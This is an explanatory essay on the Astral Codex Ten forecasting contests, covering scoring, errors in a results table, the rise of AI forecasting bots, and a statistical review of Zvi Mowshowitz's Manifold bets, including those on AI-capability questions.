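On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander measured how surprising each question's outcome was in two ways. He looked at the average score on the question and at whether people who did well overall also did well on it. If good forecasters did worse than bad ones, he took this as a sign that something unlikely had happened, such as a particular person winning the lottery.

Bitcoin's rise past $30,000 was a big surprise on both measures. Bitcoin began the year at around $16,500 and ended it at $43,000. Good forecasters were more likely than bad ones to expect it to rise, but less likely to expect it to rise that much. One reader suggested this was because people who follow Bitcoin obsessively know less about everything else.

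People were also surprised that SpaceX's Starship rocket did not reach orbit, that inflation fell so fast and that Joe Biden's approval rating stayed so low. The least surprising result was that nobody used a nuclear weapon.

A reader spotted a flaw in the second measure. Good forecasters can also lose to bad ones when the likely outcome happens, if the good forecasters were less sure of it. Alexander's table showed this pattern for the three cities in the war, though Sevastopol staying Russian was hardly an unlikely outcome.

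Breffle's app let readers check the results, but the downloadable table of scores and answers he added to it initially contained an error. He had sorted the answers to the first question, on Putin, separately from the other columns, so they appeared beside the wrong people. A reader on Astral Codex Ten noticed that these answers ran from high to low, and Breffle fixed the table.

Breffle used Brier scores, where lower is better, so a positive correlation in the app meant worse forecasts. Some readers missed this and concluded that conservatives had been the best forecasters, and one began looking for reasons why LSD users had done well. In fact, people with higher SAT scores, more forecasting experience and more trust in the mainstream media did slightly better. The strongest correlation was below 0.22, so no single trait accounted for more than about 5% of the variation in scores.

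Using the corrected table, the reader who had studied the Ukraine questions found that good forecasters had done better on all three cities, the opposite of Alexander's result. The results may differ because Breffle had only the Blind Mode answers while Alexander used Full Mode, or because one of the tables still contained a mistake. Nobody in the discussion established the cause.

### The later contests

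Metaculus ran the 2024 contest, with $2,500 in prizes (Metaculus, *ACX 2024 Predictions Contest*). A year later, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* that the results were late because Metaculus had asked him to wait while it sorted out some complications. He had also hoped to test his belief that Metaculus usually beats Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, but that comparison never happened.

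The 2025 contest offered $10,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Predictions Contest*. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* that Peter Wildeford came first out of 2,975. Wildeford had placed 20th in 2022 and 12th in Full Mode in 2023. Three finishes that high are hard to attribute to luck, and Alexander said he needed this kind of evidence to identify people with unusual skill.

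In his 2025 announcement, Alexander ranked people and bots but did not say where Metaculus' combined forecast or Manifold would have placed, so the 2023 ranking of methods remains largely untested.

Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports that one entrant had a Brier score of 0.21 on 32 questions, against 0.17 for the Metaculus community's combined forecast. The entrant was closer to the truth than the community on 13 of the 32. The entrant finished 218th, which would be the 95th percentile on the post's count of 4,557 entrants and the 93rd on Alexander's count of 2,975. If the community's forecasts came from about the same date as the entrant's, these results suggest that the crowd again beat all but a small fraction of individuals.

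The main new development in 2025 was the success of AI entrants. Two bots, GreeneiBot2 and metac-o1+asknews, finished 9th and 11th. Both were above the 99.6th percentile, slightly higher than Metaculus had placed in 2023, though against a different field and on different questions. The argument about luck applies to bots too, since the top scores among many entries tend to overstate the entrants' skill.

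AI ranked somewhat lower in other tests from 2025. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares language models with human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public fell from 2nd place to 22nd on it in about a year as AI models moved ahead. Superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In Metaculus' Summer 2025 Cup, a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551.

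When Alexander announced the 2025 winners, he mentioned research from Karger's institute suggesting that bots would overtake human forecasters in late 2026. The rules in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* allowed bots to enter as well as people, and the contest's rankings will depend on the forecasts entrants had in place on 17 January 2026.

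## Zvi Mowshowitz's bets on the contest questions

In mid-February 2023, Mowshowitz went through the contest questions one at a time and decided whether to buy (bet on yes), sell (bet on no) or hold. He compared Manifold's price with Metaculus' forecast, wrote down his reasoning and bet if the price looked wrong. If he had no strong view, he stayed out or bet about M10 (10 mana, Manifold's play money) to keep track of the question. After the year ended, he reviewed both the reasoning and the result of every bet.

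One question was whether trouble at a Ukrainian nuclear plant would force people to evacuate a populated area. Manifold gave this 40% and Metaculus 20%. Mowshowitz thought Manifold was much too high and bet M500 on No, which pushed the price down to 32%. A No share pays M1 if the event doesn't happen, so at an average price of 36% each share cost M0.64. His M500 bought about 780 shares, which would earn a profit of about M280 if nobody had to evacuate. He won M285, mostly from that first bet.

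Metaculus finished the contest far ahead of Manifold, so someone who had simply bet on Manifold in the direction of Metaculus's forecasts would probably have made money too. Part of Mowshowitz's success therefore came from knowing to consult Metaculus. When he disagreed with it, he usually bet cautiously. He put the chance that Donald Trump would tweet at about 55%, against 62% on Manifold and 72% on Metaculus, and at first bet only M10 on no. He later added to the bet and lost M300 when Trump tweeted exactly once.

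He also checked Manifold against real-money markets. On PredictIt, where people bet dollars on politics, Joe Biden's chance of winning the Democratic nomination was priced at 62%. The contest question was instead whether Biden would be the favorite at the end of 2023. Mowshowitz estimated that he would be in 60 of those 62 percentage points. He split the other 38 equally between Biden dropping out and Biden losing the primaries, and guessed that Biden would still be the year-end favorite in 7 points of the first 19 and 13 of the second, for a total of 80%. He also thought PredictIt's price was too low, so he bought Yes shares until Manifold reached 80%, and won M132.

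### How good was the record?

By his own count, Mowshowitz had bet on 42 of the questions settled so far, winning 30 and losing 12. He won 71% of these bets, while the starting odds implied about 58%. His average win and average loss were both M185.

If those odds were right and the bets were independent, he should have won about 24:

expected wins = 42 × 0.58 ≈ 24.4

standard deviation = √(42 × 0.58 × 0.42) ≈ 3.2

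Thirty wins is about 1.8 standard deviations above the number expected from a bettor with no edge. Such a bettor would win at least thirty about one time in twenty.

(The results he lists question by question actually come to 31 wins and 12 losses, with an average loss of about M170. He probably missed a small win when he added them up, and it hardly changes the calculation.)

The bigger problem is that the bets were not independent. Trump and Ron DeSantis were the two leading candidates for the Republican nomination, and Mowshowitz bet that Trump would be the favorite at the end of the year and that DeSantis wouldn't. These were nearly the same bet, and he won M465 on one and M553 on the other. He also bet that Twitter's revenue and its number of users would both grow, and lost both. Many of his other bets would have gone wrong together in a chaotic year. If the average correlation between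 two bets is ρ, the standard deviation becomes

√(42 × 0.58 × 0.42 × (1 + 41ρ))

A correlation of 0.05 between the bets raises the standard deviation of the number of wins from 3.2 to 5.6. Thirty wins is then one standard deviation above the expected number, and luck alone would produce at least that many about one time in six.

The odds also varied a lot from bet to bet, which makes the win count slightly more impressive, because a mix of favorites and long shots produces less random variation than the same number of bets at 58%. If half his bets had an 80% chance and half had 36%, the standard deviation would fall to 2.9. But counting wins treats a bet at 90% the same as one at 30%, so someone who only backs heavy favorites can win most of the time and still lose money.

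Profit avoids that problem but depends heavily on a few bets. Mowshowitz made about M3,700 overall, and his four biggest wins came to about M2,500.

He also kept trading all year. In a footnote to *2024 ACX Predictions* (2024), he said that the record included these later trades and that they gave him an "unfair advantage". They inflated his profit more than his number of wins. On every question he traded, the side he took first would have produced the same win or loss, but he often added to his bets once the answer was clearer. He first bet M10 that Tether, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth a dollar, would not fall below 98 cents for a full day. He ended up winning M239 because the market's probability of a fall stayed high for months while the danger faded.

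His larger opening bets did better than his token ones. He won six and lost four of the questions he opened with a token bet of about M10, and won 25 and lost eight of the rest. The sample is too small to prove much, but this is the pattern one would expect if he had some idea of when he knew something.

### The AI bets

Mowshowitz bet on all six AI questions. When he reviewed the bets, he had won three and lost two, and one was still open.

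| Question | First bet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 released | M500 on yes | Won M58 |
| Image model wins Alexander's bet | M270 on no | Still open |
| Self-driving taxi from Oakland | M250 on no | Won M73 |
| Damaging deepfake | M200 on no | Lost M153 |
| AI wins a programming competition | M100 on yes | Lost M74 |
| "DALL-E, but for videos" | M1,000 on yes | Won M200 |

Mowshowitz's five settled AI bets earned M104. But Manifold's prices implied that he would win about three and a half of them, so the bets are no evidence that he could predict better than the market.

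Mowshowitz thought neither OpenAI nor Microsoft would hold GPT-4 back, because neither cared enough about problems like those Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was causing, or about the danger of AI killing everyone. In hindsight, he thought the price should have been above 95%.

Mowshowitz's largest opening bet on an AI question was on the one about video. The criteria were easy to meet, and he doubted that a company would hold back a product just because it wasn't ready. The main risk he saw was Alexander deciding the results weren't good enough. He put the chance of a yes resolution in the low 90s.

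Mowshowitz was skeptical about the self-driving taxi because self-driving cars had repeatedly proved harder to deploy than they looked. He could not see anyone letting them into rush-hour traffic.

Mowshowitz lost on the programming competition because he put too much weight on momentum. He reasoned that AI was improving fast and attracting heavy investment, that a company would have good reason to stage a win for publicity, and that a single report in a major news outlet would be enough to resolve the question as yes. He put the chance at 50% or more. He explained why a company would want to win a contest but said little about whether its model could beat the best human programmers. Afterwards he said he had been clearly wrong and made no excuses about the question's wording.

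The deepfake bet is harder to judge. Mowshowitz found voice copying "scary good" and was puzzled that it hadn't already caused more harm. The worst case he knew of was fake pornography of Twitch streamers, which nobody involved had believed was real. Something seemed to be holding the harm back, and he saw no particular reason for that to change in 2023. But newspapers had become more eager to report even minor harm from AI. He settled on about 35%, the same as Metaculus. He lost, and even after the ruling he did not know which article had counted or who had been harmed.

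Mowshowitz bet against the 71% price on the image question because he thought the judge, Edwin Chen, would be hard to satisfy. He agreed with Chen that Alexander had not won the bet in 2022, since the raven was on the woman's head instead of her shoulder. But he noticed that Chen's standard was stricter than the bet seemed to require. Chen appeared to want pictures from which a person could work out the original prompt, which is harder than matching a description the viewer has already read.

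While waiting for the question to resolve, Mowshowitz made two images for each prompt with DALL-E 3. One prompt was a clear success, another was borderline, a third might have worked with more attempts, and the last two looked hopeless. This was close to what Chen's raters found. The question resolved No. At 71%, a No share cost M0.29, so M270 would have bought about 930 shares. If he kept them, his profit would have been about M660, more than six times what he made on the other five AI questions together.

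### Long shots and judges

Mowshowitz thought his main advantage came from betting against unlikely events. When Manifold put an event at 25% or less and he thought that was too high, it almost never happened. One example was whether the membership of the US Supreme Court would change. Actuarial tables gave about a 13% chance that at least one of the nine justices would die within a year, and he thought the real chance was lower given what was known about their health. He also thought nobody was likely to retire. He bet M250 on no, which lowered the market's probability to 17%, and won M59.

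Prices for long shots on Manifold could stay too high because betting against them earned little. Mowshowitz bet M100 that nobody would use a nuclear weapon in war and won M4, after tying up the money for most of a year. A trader who expects to make more than 4% elsewhere has little reason to make that bet, even if everyone knows the price is too high. People also tend to overrate dramatic possibilities once somebody has asked about them.

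His results fit this explanation. Over the whole contest, his opening bets on no won 21 times and lost five, while his bets on yes won ten and lost seven. Four of the ten winning yes bets were also bets that nothing would change, since they were that Biden, Vladimir Putin, Rishi Sunak and Elon Musk would keep their positions. But bets against unlikely events should win most of the time even if the prices are right. If ten independent events each have a 20% chance, there is an 11% chance that none of them happens, and that chance is higher if the events tend to happen together.

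Betting against surprises can look excellent for several quiet years and then lose on many questions at once. Mowshowitz saw this weakness. He wrote, "I assume I ran lucky," and noted that 2023 had lacked the kind of unforeseeable event that tends to set off others.

He also learned to pay attention to who was judging a question and exactly what it asked. His best result was on whether China would report more than 25 million Covid cases. Far more people than that had plainly been infected, but China had stopped publishing numbers, and the count the question relied on was coming out at zero. Mowshowitz bet that it would stay there. He staked M400 and won M941, about a quarter of his profit for the year. Traders kept betting on how many people had caught Covid, when the question was about what the government would confirm, so he could bet against an event he considered unlikely at an average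 market probability of about 70%. He can't count on such favorable odds every year.

Mowshowitz sold his first bet against a new augmented reality headset at a profit, then bet against it again without realising that a product already counted, and lost M182. He said that a remarkably large share of his big losses on Manifold came from misreading a question or missing something obvious.

### Forecasting 2024 blind

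Mowshowitz's method made it hard to tell what he believed. He saw the market's price before forming an opinion, and usually moved the price only part of the way towards his own estimate. He didn't calculate his calibration for 2023, because the calibration of forecasts anchored to the market mostly reflects the market's own. The same problem had arisen with Alexander's April 2020 questions. According to Alexander in *Mantic Monday*, Mowshowitz forecast them after seeing Alexander's answers, while another Less Wrong user, Bucky, answered without looking.

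In his review of the 2023 bets, Mowshowitz repeatedly regretted being too cautious. He wrote in *2024 ACX Predictions* that the bets showed "a clear lack of confidence in taking on the market". So for 2024 he first made a blind forecast, in which he could look up facts and financial prices but not prediction markets. He then looked at Manifold, traded, and chose a final number to enter on Metaculus.

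| 2024 question | Blind forecast | Manifold | Entered on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| US loosens the legal classification of cannabis | 80% | 34% | 55% |
| NASA sends astronauts towards the Moon | 85% | 17% | 22% |
| AI wins a coding contest on Codeforces | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| OpenAI publishes a description of Q*, a rumoured discovery | 35% | 26% | 26% |

Mowshowitz moved further towards the market when he thought he knew less about a question. He had first heard of the Moon mission minutes before forecasting it. He based his 85% on how rarely NASA had delayed launches that were nearly ready, but the main risk was a delay much earlier in the preparations. Once he saw the market, he moved almost all the way to its estimate. On the cannabis question, he ended up about halfway between his original forecast and Manifold's, and called his answer both arrogant and cowardly.

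Mowshowitz did not change his position on the coding contest, and his argument was better than the one he had made a year earlier. He said AI could now match a programmer at about the 85th percentile, but winning would take someone near the 99.99th, and he doubted that a year was enough to get there. The question resolved no.

Halfway through 2024, Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest Halfway Review* (2024) compared his blind forecasts with those of the Metaculus community. Only five of the questions had resolved, so the review estimated the final Brier scores by treating the community's latest probabilities as correct. If a forecaster said p and the true chance is q, the expected score is

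(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is the same for everyone, so expected scores differ only because of how far each forecast is from q. Mowshowitz's expected score was 0.183, compared with 0.176 for the review's author, who had also forecast without much research, and 0.167 for the community's forecasts from the entry deadline. But this method favors the community, because it compares everyone's forecasts with the community's later opinion. If Mowshowitz had known something the community still hadn't noticed by the summer, it would have counted against him.
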